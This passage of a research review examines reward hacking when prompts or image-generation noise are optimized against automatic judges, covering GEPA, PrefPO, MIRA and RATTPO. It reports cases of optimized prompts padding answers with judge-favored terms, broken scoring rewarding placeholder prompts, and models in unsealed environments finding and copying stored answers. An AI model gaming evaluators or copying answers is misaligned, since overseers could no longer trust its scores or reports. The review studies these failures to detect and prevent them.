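An optimized system prompt applies to every later request, so a trick written into it affects them all, whereas a trick that fools the evaluator in a refinement loop of this kind spoils only the one essay the loop produces. Wahi points out that system prompts have a compensating advantage because developers can read a stored prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one.

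Refinement can exploit anything that raises the score of one essay, while a shared prompt has to raise the average score over many inputs, which favors tricks that work on almost any input, such as a stock phrase or a fixed format.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a widely used prompt optimizer that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present as an alternative to reinforcement learning. It starts with a simple prompt, a set of training tasks and a scoring function. It sets some of the tasks aside for validation and then repeats these steps:

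1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first holds only the original.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a small batch of training tasks and record the traces, meaning the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its answers.
3. Score each run and collect any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
4. Show a language model the prompt, traces, scores and evaluator's text, and ask it to diagnose the failures and write a better instruction.
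5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If a system uses several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for answering, GEPA rewrites them one at a time.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1. The search tends to get stuck if it always rewrites the current best prompt, because small edits to that prompt soon stop helping. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, then drops those that another prompt matches or beats on every task. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the more often GEPA picks it. On four benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting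 the best prompt.

GEPA raised the same model's average over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark, most of which only scored candidates on the validation tasks. Both averages are from new questions, so the gain did not come simply from memorizing the training tasks. But the same metrics graded the new questions, and a prompt that exploits an error in a metric will usually exploit it on new questions too. Detecting this kind of exploit requires a different measure of quality.

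Step 4 also changes how an optimizer can find an exploit. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the exploit by chance before a reward can reinforce it. GEPA's language model instead reads the evaluator's comments. If a judge marks an answer down for leaving out a term, the next prompt can require that term, even if the model had never used it.

The evaluator can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. In *Object Aligner*, Drchal (2026) drives GEPA with a program that compares structured data with a reference answer and lists the corrections that would raise the score, ranked by how many points each would recover. Using the program this way helped or made no difference on every dataset tested. If the score were faulty, such a list would be just as useful for exploiting it.

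### When does a prompt have leverage?

Prompt optimization works well on some tasks and barely at all on others. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain the difference by splitting the variation in scores into two parts. Suppose an optimizer tries $N$ system prompts on one question, samples $M$ responses with each, and marks every response right or wrong. Each prompt has a true success rate $p$. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of these rates across the prompts, and $v$ the average of $p(1-p)$. The expected variance of the measured scores is

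$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M} + s^2.$$

The variance in scores has two parts. The variance among responses comes from chance, because the same prompt gives different responses on different runs, and more sampling reduces it. The variance among prompts comes from real differences between them, which are all an optimizer can use.

An optimizer might compare 16 prompts whose true success rates average 50%. If those rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it needs about 93 responses per prompt before random variation in the measured rates shrinks to the size of the real differences between prompts. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it needs about five.

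Gao, Wang and colleagues compared how much the choice of system prompt and luck affected scores on two benchmarks. The prompt mattered more on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys strict rules about its output. Luck mattered more on AIME, a mathematics competition. They then trained a small Qwen model to write system prompts, rewarding it based on the accuracy of a frozen copy of the same model using those prompts. Accuracy rose on IFBench and stayed flat on AIME. GEPA, another method for optimizing prompts, showed the same pattern.

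Adding more AIME questions made the system prompts even harder to tell apart, because a prompt that helps on one question may hurt on another, and these differences average out over many questions. The researchers therefore selected a few questions on which the prompts differed most. Training on two questions from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%. Four other selected subsets gave between 45.0% and 50.1%, so part of the best result may be due to luck in the choice of questions.

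On IFBench, smaller training sets had the opposite effect:

| Tasks used for training | Gain in training score | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| 64 | +0.15 | 39.5% |
| 16 | +0.18 | 37.4% |
| 4 | +0.25 | 35.7% |
| 1 | +0.38 | 35.4% |

With smaller training sets, the training score rose more and accuracy on new tasks rose less. The checker made no mistakes that would explain this. The prompts had overfitted, or become too specific to the training tasks. GEPA's prompt for AIME had a similar flaw. It included detailed advice on one type of geometry problem and left accuracy on AIME 2025 at 46.9%, about where it started. Some developers try to prevent this only by instructing the optimizer. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, gives a recipe for running GEPA that includes an instruction, in capital letters, not to hack the reward or cheat to fit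 the data.

The variance split also suggests that prompt optimization will most easily find exploits that work on every question. If a judge overrates a stock phrase, one instruction can put the phrase into every answer. The gain is similar on every question, so averaging doesn't cancel it out, while real improvements in reasoning may help on some questions and hurt on others. A large and varied training set could then make the exploit stand out more clearly than the improvements. This is a prediction from the analysis by Gao, Wang and colleagues. They didn't test it, and their experiments used small models and automatic checks of correctness.

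### How far can a prompt move a model?

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times more common, but rewriting the prompt has no such limit. Suppose a model answers an English question in French once in a million tries. Telling it to answer in French makes that nearly certain, which shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at least $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats. Best-of-1,000 can shift it by at most 5.9 nats. Limiting the prompt's length leaves the optimizer a finite number of texts to choose from, but as Wahi notes, it doesn't usefully limit the KL divergence.

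Prompts can also make a model's behaviour much less varied. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applied GEPA to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model playing tic-tac-toe. The best prompt modestly improved the model's rating. Against a simple rule-based opponent, the model played 96 different games out of 200 with the original prompt and only 6 with the optimized one. Winning was the aim, so this isn't reward hacking, but the same narrowing around an exploit would make it appear in nearly every output.

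The effect of a prompt can be hard to predict from its wording. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made a model fail at mathematics. The prompts still had to contain everything needed for the task and could not contradict it. The winning prompt mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. On 30 AIME problems with five attempts each, it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. A reviewer would notice the trivia but have little reason to expect this result. Because the researchers rewarded failure, the experiment shows that a prompt can have this effect but doesn't show that ordinary optimization tends to produce such prompts.

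### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the clearest case of hacking by prompt optimization. The prompts were optimized automatically in a production system that reviewed contracts for clauses that broke company policy. For each clause, the system had to decide whether there was a violation, quote the offending text and explain its reasoning. An LLM judge compared the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. This is the case described at the start of this report, in which the judge's approval rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision.

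The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt to make every explanation open with a rigid preamble full of them. The new prompt broke no rule and used no tools. Testing it on new contracts would not have exposed the problem if the same judge had graded the explanations, because they would have opened with the preamble too.

Other failures in the same project had different causes:

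- **An error in the scoring code.** One optimizer was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring its code-quality ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring code couldn't read, so the code silently entered a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted the broken prompt.
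- **An error in the labels.** A fault in the data pipeline marked some contracts as compliant when human reviewers had said they were not. One contract lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the omission, the judge counted the report as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- **Too few examples.** Tuning a judge's prompt on 15 code directories brought its exact agreement with human ratings to 80%. On all 54 directories, agreement was 51.9%. If the 54 included the original 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the other 39. Another model had written the reference ratings for those 39, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

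Automatic checks also rejected three proposed prompts that told the model to read files or run commands. Such prompts were risky because, in earlier runs without a sealed environment, models had found the stored answers and copied them. One system got a perfect score on a set of 47 contract cases this way, but scored 68.1% without access to files. No prompt had told those models to cheat, but one that sent them looking through files could have made cheating routine.

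These examples show how prompt optimization goes wrong, but not how often. They come from one author's account of one project, and the pass rates come from single runs on between 9 and 100 cases. None of the ten test sets is the right size to produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures were probably measured on different sets of cases. The rise is still far larger than the variation Wahi saw between repeated runs, which was usually one case at most.

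### Prompts that demand more than the task does

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) tried to count hacked prompts across a whole benchmark. They used 148 writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned letter. On every task, GPT-4o had broken the rules in at least one of 20 attempts. An optimizer then rewrote each task's prompt to make GPT-4o follow the rules more reliably.

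The researchers compared two optimizers. TextGrad asks a language model to criticize an output, uses the criticism to revise the prompt, and keeps revising the same prompt. PrefPO, the researchers' own method, has a model compare the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, then rewrites the prompt whose output lost. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, tells the optimizer to change as little as possible.

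The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 whether each prompt gamed the criteria. It voted three times on each prompt, and the majority decided.

| Prompts | Flagged as gaming the criteria | Tasks where all 20 outputs passed | Average length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | None, by selection | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 times |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 times |
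| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 times |

TextGrad and PrefPO had nearly the same pass rates, but the judge flagged TextGrad's prompts more than twice as often. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. PrefPO may make more cautious edits because comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and its edits may build up less because it doesn't keep revising a single prompt.

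The judge defined gaming more narrowly than reward hacking, flagging any prompt that added restrictions on structure or format that the criteria didn't require. For example, one task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Another prompt cut a 300-word limit to 200. The outputs still met the user's stated rules, so the higher pass rates were real. The extra restrictions may have made the writing worse, as the researchers argue, but the researchers didn't measure writing quality, so the 85.8% can't be treated as a rate of reward hacking.

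The judge's labels are also uncertain because no human checked them. The judge flagged 19 of the 148 original prompts, which no optimizer had touched, including one that only asked for a response in English. It was unanimous on most prompts, but it could have made the same mistake all three times. TextGrad's prompts were also much longer, so they had more room for unnecessary rules. The gap between the methods is large enough that TextGrad probably does add more restrictions, although the evidence comes from PrefPO's developers.

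### Do the gains carry over to another judge?

If a prompt raises a score by exploiting one judge's habits, much of the gain should disappear when another judge grades the same answers. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on open questions from Swiss law exams, using two LLM judges, the lenient Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3. The optimizer, ProTeGi, has a language model criticize answers that scored lower than those from the original prompt, then edit the prompt to fix the faults.

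The researchers optimized a prompt for each of four models, once with each judge. They optimized the prompts on 300 questions and ran the final test on 2,541 others. The table gives the gain over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering the questions | Optimized for the lenient judge: lenient score | Same prompt: strict score | Optimized for the strict judge: strict score | Same prompt: lenient score |
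|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |
| Average | +5.7 | +6.7 | +4.2 | +3.1 |

All eight prompts also raised the other judge's score. Those optimized for the lenient judge gained slightly more, on average, from the strict judge than from the lenient one. Those optimized for the strict judge lost about a quarter of their gain when the lenient judge graded the answers, which is what mild exploitation of the strict judge would look like. (The judges also use their scales differently, so a point from one may not equal a point from the other.)

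Elganayni and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' comments. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, and the optimizer responded with general methods for analysing a case. The strict judge mostly pointed out errors, and the optimizer responded with prohibitions and rules for particular cases, including one about partnership taxation. Some of the resulting prompts also contained legal-sounding frameworks that are not methods for solving cases.

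Optimizing for several judges at once worked less well. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers optimized for the lowest score from a panel of judges, which rose by only 0.79 points. When the two main judges graded the answers separately, the lenient judge's score rose by 0.99 points and the strict judge's fell by 0.78. Neither change was much larger than the statistical uncertainty. The researchers blame conflicting feedback, since one judge asked for more material while the other penalized additions.

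Despite the title, the study offers little evidence that the prompts exploited the judges. The gains from the lenient judge's feedback seem more likely to reflect real improvements or a weakness that both judges share. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. All ten were also longer, and neither judge penalized the extra length, so length is an obvious candidate for a shared weakness. Ten answers chosen for their large gains can't show whether the typical answer improved, and the study had no independent legal grading of the full test.

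The optimization was also light, with each run lasting six rounds and keeping only the best prompt after each one. For three of the four models, the prompt optimized for the lenient judge scored higher with the strict judge than the prompt optimized for the strict judge did. The search had therefore not reached the highest score the strict judge would give, and a longer search might have found more exploits.

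## What happens when an image generator's noise or prompt is optimized?

An image generator takes a prompt and a sample of random noise, and an optimizer can search over either one while the weights stay frozen. The prompt is short, readable text. The noise is thousands of numbers, and a reward's gradient shows how to change all of them at once. In published experiments, optimizing the noise has turned pictures almost completely black, while optimizing the prompt has mostly produced modest gains that partly carry over to other scorers. But those experiments used different rewards and optimized them by different amounts, so the choice of input may not explain the difference in results.

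### Gradient ascent on the starting noise

Let $G(z,p)$ be the picture that a frozen generator makes from noise $z$ and prompt $p$. Noise optimization starts from a random $z$, generates the picture, scores it, and repeats the update

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z \hat{R}(G(z,p),\,p), \qquad \nabla_z \hat{R} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{G}\, \hat{R},$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The factor $\nabla_G \hat{R}$ is the reward's gradient for the finished picture, which may point towards an adversarial pattern. The factor $\partial G/\partial z$ passes on only those changes that the generator can make by altering its noise. The generator therefore acts as a filter, which methods that edit the unfinished picture directly do not have.

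Sending a gradient back through dozens of denoising steps is slow and numerically unstable. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), short for reward-based noise optimization, avoids this problem by using generators that other researchers had compressed to work in a single step. Earlier methods needed 10 to 40 minutes per picture, while ReNO makes 50 updates in 20 to 50 seconds.

Eyring and colleagues present ReNO as an alternative to fine-tuning, which they say is especially prone to reward hacking and often relies on too few prompts to generalize. Their argument is that a frozen generator has learned to turn ordinary noise into realistic pictures. If the search keeps the noise ordinary, the pictures should stay realistic too. ReNO therefore adds a term to the reward that keeps the length of the noise vector near its usual value:

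$$K(z) = (d-1)\ln\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in $z$. This term is largest when $\lVert z\rVert^2 = d-1$. With 16,384 values, the preferred length is about 128, and the length of random noise varies around that with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

The length term still leaves a great deal of freedom. Moving typical noise 13 units in a direction unrelated to it raises its length only from 128 to about 128.7, which is still normal, so the length term barely changes. Yet the chance that a random sample lies that far out in a direction fixed in advance is less than one in $10^{38}$. Gradient ascent can therefore reach noise that best-of-N would in practice never draw.

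ReNO has other safeguards. It stops after 50 updates, limits the size of each one, and combines four scorers: CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. Eyring and colleagues say that finding the best possible noise is undesirable, because that noise could be an adversarial input that exploits the scorers.

They tried the method on a crude reward for making a picture as blue or as red as possible. The optimizer recolored the car in the picture first and then started on the background, but the picture did not collapse into a single color. Optimizing with the four scorers raised the average GenEval score of SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, from 0.49 to 0.62. GenEval is a benchmark that uses an object detector to check pictures against their prompts. In a large online study, people preferred the optimized pictures to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones 77% of the time. When the researchers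 optimized for three of the scorers and measured the fourth, the fourth score rose for 74% to 98% of pictures, depending on the generator and the scorer. The pictures also became more varied.

These results show that a light search with good safeguards can improve pictures, but not that noise optimization resists hacking in general. Optimizing CLIPScore alone lowered SD-Turbo's aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. When Eyring and colleagues briefly optimized an aesthetic score, it rose but the pictures did not always look better, which they attribute to the scorer not taking the prompt into account. The fine-tuned model they compared with ReNO was trained on more than 800,000 human preferences, not on ReNO's four scorers, so the comparison can't show which approach hacks a given reward more.

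### How noise optimization produced black pictures

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) found severe reward hacking with direct noise optimization (DNO), an earlier method that adjusts both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each denoising step. With 100 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO adjusts about 1.6 million numbers, compared with 16,384 for the starting noise alone. Unlike guidance, which steers within a single run, DNO generates a complete image before each update.

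When the reward was darkness, DNO made almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat specified in one prompt. When the reward was brightness and the prompt was for a black animal, the pictures turned mostly white. Both happened even though DNO already penalized noise that stopped looking random.

Eyring and colleagues used a similar color reward, but their pictures did not collapse. Their method optimized far fewer numbers and used a one-step generator, smaller updates and a different noise penalty. Any of these could explain the different result.

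Zhai and colleagues conclude that constraints on the noise are not enough, because noise samples that are close together can give very different pictures. They show examples from a real generator, but their proof covers only a simple model in which each step multiplies the image by a constant $\theta$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a long run with $|\theta|>1$, the KL divergence between the outputs from two starting points is approximately

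$$\frac{\theta^2-1}{2\sigma^2}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

For any fixed $\theta$, nearby noise samples give nearby output distributions. With $\theta = 1.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, noise samples 0.1 apart give distributions that differ by only about 0.001 nats. The proof shows only that no single bound holds for every network, since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily large. A large change in the picture is also not necessarily hacking, because two unrelated noise samples normally give different but equally good pictures of a cat.

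**MIRA's loss.** Zhai and colleagues' remedy, also called MIRA, penalizes changes in the output instead of changes in the noise. It aims to minimize

$$-\hat{R}(x_0,p) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\,p_\theta(x_0\mid z,p)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x_0\mid z_0,p)\,\right],$$

where $x_0$ is the finished picture, $z_0$ is the original noise and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. No one can compute this divergence for real pictures, so MIRA uses a substitute. At every step, the denoising network estimates the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable, called the score function $s$. MIRA adds up the squared lengths of these estimates over a run,

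$$S(z) = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t \mid z,p)\rVert^2,$$

and replaces the KL term with $S(z_0) - S(z)$.

The penalty is a rough substitute for the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, but $S(z_0)-S(z)$ is negative whenever the optimized run has the larger sum, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Fixing the noise at every step also determines the picture completely, and the KL divergence between two different fixed pictures is infinite. The penalty is better understood as a practical measure of drift than as an estimate of the divergence in the formula. Zhai and colleagues leave an analysis of its accuracy to future work.

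MIRA did reduce drift by a separate measure called CMMD, a statistical distance between each method's pictures and 900 ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA.

The table gives results for 45 animal prompts. The aesthetic and darkness columns come from separate runs that optimized those rewards, and the CLIPScores come from the aesthetic runs.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore after optimizing for aesthetics | Darkness |
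|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | Not reported | 0.09 |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 0.35 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 1.04 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 0.89 |

Zhai and colleagues asked 100 volunteers which pictures they would rather receive for a given prompt. When the reward was the aesthetic score, they preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. But MIRA raised that score only about 8% as much as DNO did, and less than choosing the best of 50 pictures did, so the volunteers were mostly comparing heavily optimized pictures with barely optimized ones. This is good evidence that DNO had optimized too far, but it can't show that the penalty works better than stopping DNO early. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early would also give better CLIPScores and lower rewards.

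The darkness results are stronger evidence for the penalty. MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's gain in darkness, and its example pictures still showed the animal. GPT-4o, used here in place of human judges, chose MIRA's pictures over DNO's 64% of the time. It had been instructed to avoid completely black or white pictures unless the prompt required them.

MIRA's advantage among human raters shrank in two smaller tests on newer generators, with HPSv2 as the reward. MIRA won 55.75% of comparisons with DNO on SDXL and 63.35% with ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

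### Projecting the gradient onto valid noise

Constraints on the noise can work much better than DNO's results suggest. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, argue that earlier methods failed because a large enough reward could outweigh their soft penalties. ReNO's length term also allows vectors that look nothing like noise, such as one with a single value of 128 and 16,383 zeros.

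Their method uses the fact that any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. In white noise, the kind these generators expect, every frequency has the same strength on average. A visible pattern in the noise concentrates strength in a few frequencies. Hwang and Sung divide the frequencies into blocks of 16 and require the magnitudes $|y_j|$ in each block to satisfy

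$$\sum_j |y_j| = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\times 16 \approx 14.2, \qquad \sum_j |y_j|^2 = 16.$$

These are the average values for real noise. The equation on the right fixes the block's total energy, and the one on the left keeps that energy from all being at a single frequency. If it were, that frequency's magnitude and the sum on the left would both be 4.

Each update has four steps:

1. Generate a picture, score it, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the noise.
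2. Find the closest vector to the gradient that satisfies both equations in every block. This changes the strength of each wave but not its position.
3. Move the noise in that direction.
4. Apply the same correction to the noise itself.

Real noise almost satisfies the equations already. In a million random samples, the cosine similarity between a sample and its corrected version never fell below 0.988, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The correction makes a much larger change to a gradient that would draw a pattern into the noise, because it spreads the gradient's strength over all the frequencies.

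Hwang and Sung optimized an aesthetic score on FLUX-schnell, a fast text-to-image model, using 200 updates per picture. HPSv2 and ImageReward were held out.

| Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| Gradient ascent without constraints | 7.01 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| Penalty on the noise's mean and correlations, as in DNO | 7.02 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
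| Penalty on its frequencies | 7.13 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| Projected gradient only | 8.65 | 0.289 | 0.768 |
| Projected gradient and noise | 8.91 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

Unconstrained ascent hacked the aesthetic score and cut ImageReward by half. The full method raised the aesthetic score much further while keeping both held-out scores at their original levels. Because the best-protected method also reached the highest proxy reward, weaker optimization can't explain its results, though it may be the only reason a safeguard looked good in many earlier experiments.

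Hwang and Sung also tested a looser constraint, replacing the small blocks with a single block covering the whole spectrum. The aesthetic score still reached 7.88, but HPSv2 fell to 0.262, below its level without optimization. The method was otherwise the same, so the looser constraint must have caused the drop.

The full method avoided reward hacking only if people would find its pictures more attractive, but Hwang and Sung did not ask people to judge them. The aesthetic score rose by almost half, while HPSv2, a human-preference score, rose by about 1%. A large improvement in appearance would probably have raised HPSv2 more, so these figures can't rule out reward hacking.

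The results were more convincing when the target was PickScore. Over 1,000 prompts, PickScore rose from 0.227 to 0.266 and HPSv2 from 0.286 to 0.315, while the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. But PickScore and HPSv2 build on the same type of pretrained network, so they may share some errors.

Zhai and colleagues' claim that noise constraints are insufficient therefore holds for the penalty they tested, but may not hold for a strict projection. Hwang and Sung's main tests used human-preference scorers and one-step generators, so they don't show whether the method would keep a white cat visible when the reward favors dark images.

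### Which prompt should the picture match?

Prompt optimization for images needs a rule that the noise methods don't, because rewriting the prompt changes the request itself. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, state the objective as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{M}(p_0)} \mathbb{E}_z\left[\hat{R}(G(z,p),\,p_0)\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the user's prompt and $\mathcal{M}(p_0)$ is the set of prompts with the same meaning. The generator sees the rewritten prompt $p$, but the scorer compares the picture with $p_0$.

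Scoring images against $p$ would let the optimizer make the task easier. One test prompt asks for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, holding a cane and a garbage bag, in the style of Van Gogh. The generator often gets some of these details wrong. With this scoring rule, the optimizer could shorten the prompt to "a raccoon" and get a full score for a picture with no hat, cane or bag.

Scoring against $p_0$ helps only if the score depends on $p_0$. An aesthetic score does not, so the only protection is the requirement that $p$ belong to $\mathcal{M}(p_0)$. No program can check that exactly, so Kim, Cha and colleagues enforce it by telling the language model that writes the prompts to preserve the original meaning.

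### Searching with 160 candidate prompts

Their optimizer, RATTPO, receives no description of the reward and has to work out from the scores what it favors. For each user prompt, it runs 20 rounds of eight candidates:

1. In the opening round, a language model writes eight paraphrases of the user's prompt.
2. The generator makes ten pictures from each candidate, using the same ten noise samples every time, and RATTPO averages their scores.
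3. The language model compares up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst prompts so far and proposes four hypotheses about what would raise the score, such as specifying the lighting.
4. It writes two new prompts for each hypothesis, with the eight best prompts as examples, and the process returns to step 2.

After 160 candidates, RATTPO returns the prompt with the highest average score. The researchers then score that prompt on ten new noise samples, so it gains no advantage in the final test from having happened to suit the original ten.

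The experiments used SDXL-Turbo with four rewards. Of these, DSG turns the user's prompt into yes-or-no questions and has a vision model answer them from the picture. LLMGrader is modeled on the 0-to-100 AI grader that Ma and colleagues used. ViPer predicts how much a particular person will like a picture, based on pictures that person previously liked or disliked.

| Reward | Original prompt | Best of 160 plain paraphrases | RATTPO |
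|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.813 | 1.062 | 1.191 |
| DSG | 0.475 | 0.617 | 0.650 |
| LLMGrader | 86.0 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| ViPer | 0.497 | 0.592 | 0.694 |

Choosing among plain paraphrases, which the language model wrote without seeing any scores, produced between half and four fifths of the gain.

To check whether the gains were real, Kim, Cha and colleagues scored the same pictures in other ways. The prompts optimized for ImageReward also raised HPSv2, from 0.260 to 0.279. For DSG, they kept the questions but had a different vision model answer them. The gain was 0.131 with that model, about three quarters of the 0.175 gain with the original one.

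The missing quarter could be mild exploitation of the original model's mistakes, but it could also have more ordinary causes. Selecting prompts by any noisy scorer overstates the gain, even if the noise is harmless. The researchers also chose the 64 test prompts for their low DSG scores. If the original vision model had scored some of them too low, rewording could recover points that the other model had never deducted. However, both versions used the same questions, so the check can't reveal a gain that came from bad questions.

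The ViPer results are harder to interpret. RATTPO raised the target user's predicted preference by 0.197 but that of nine other users by only 0.021. Kim, Cha and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompts adapt to the individual. But prompts that exploited errors specific to one user's scorer would give the same result, and the researchers did not show the images to the users.

They also checked for semantic drift by asking a language model whether the optimized prompts had changed the style, objects, attributes, counts or relations in the original. It found no drift in any category for RATTPO, with either ImageReward or DSG as the reward. With 64 prompts per reward, the true rate could still be up to about 5%.

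The test was also lenient. The judge read only the two prompts, not any images, and was instructed to ignore compatible additions. RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a request for a classic cream-colored car on a sunlit Mediterranean road, with olive trees and lavender fields. This passes because nothing in it contradicts the original, though the additions might not suit a user who wanted an ordinary car on an ordinary road.

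### Trained prompt rewriters

The same judge did find drift in prompts from Promptist, an older language model trained to rewrite image prompts, mainly for aesthetics. On the DSG prompts, the drift rate ranged from 7.8% for style and counts to 15.6% for objects. PAG, another trained rewriter, reached 37.5% for objects. On the short prompts used for ImageReward, Promptist showed drift only in relations, at 4.7%, perhaps because a five-word prompt contains little to contradict.

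Promptist often adds the names of popular artists and stock phrases such as "Trending on artstation". Like the stock phrases in optimized system prompts, these additions can raise a score for almost any subject. The drift figures show that the prompts Promptist learned to write for one purpose sometimes changed the request when the researchers used them for another. They don't measure how badly Promptist hacks its own reward, because it wasn't trained on DSG.

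A newer prompt rewriter shows a clearer trade-off. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite prompts for frozen image generators. An AI judge compared pictures from different rewrites, and training made the model more likely to produce the winning rewrite. The general version earned reward for picture quality and for two measures of how well pictures matched the original prompt. The aesthetic version also earned reward for visual appeal.

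The researchers then had a different judge, GPT-4o, compare the results with pictures from DALL-E 3. The table gives the share of comparisons won on appeal and on matching the prompt.

| Generator and prompt | Appeal | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original prompt | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, general rewriter | 49.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, aesthetic rewriter | 80.0% | 39.1% |
| JanusPro, original prompt | 18.1% | 39.2% |
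| JanusPro, general rewriter | 26.8% | 42.1% |
| JanusPro, aesthetic rewriter | 61.2% | 31.7% |

On FLUX.1-dev, adding the aesthetic reward removed most of the improvement in matching the prompt. On JanusPro, it pushed matching below the level of the original prompts, even though two of the four rewards were for matching. The large gain in appeal carried over to a new judge, so the optimization did not simply exploit the training judge. The loss in matching occurred despite readable prompts and is closer to the trade-offs that Ma and colleagues found when they searched over noise, where raising one quality lowered another.

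### Why are the results with prompts milder?

The worst results from noise optimization came from extreme optimization. On SDXL-Turbo, light noise optimization did at least as well as prompt optimization on a held-out scorer, HPSv2. ReNO, which optimizes noise, raised HPSv2 by 0.030 when it optimized its other three scorers. RATTPO, which optimizes prompts, raised it by 0.019 when it optimized ImageReward. The two papers used different prompts, and ReNO's gain was measured on the same image it had optimized, while RATTPO's was averaged over fresh noise. Still, the comparison gives no sign that light noise optimization leads to more reward hacking than prompt optimization.

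Gradients are much of the reason noise optimization can go further. On the darkness reward, best-of-50 achieved only 28% of DNO's gain. A prompt optimizer can't follow a gradient in the same way, because there is no small step between one word and the next. But hacking can still happen without ordinary gradients. Zhai and colleagues also rewarded pictures for compressing into small JPEG files, and JPEG's rounding steps block those gradients. Optimizing the noise still reduced a blue pig to an almost blank picture.

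A prompt also has to work across several pictures, whereas an optimized noise sample has to exploit the scorer in only one. Kim, Cha and colleagues scored every prompt on ten pictures and tested the winner on ten more. A faint pattern that exploits the scorer in one picture would rarely work across all of them, but a prompt that exploits the scorer's general bias toward sunsets or lavender fields would.

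A small budget is a less convincing explanation for RATTPO's lack of drift, because Promptist drifted with only 16 candidates per prompt, while RATTPO showed no drift with 160. The budget may still have limited other kinds of hacking, since RATTPO's scores were rising when the search ended. Its ViPer score rose from 0.658 after 80 candidates to 0.694 after 160.

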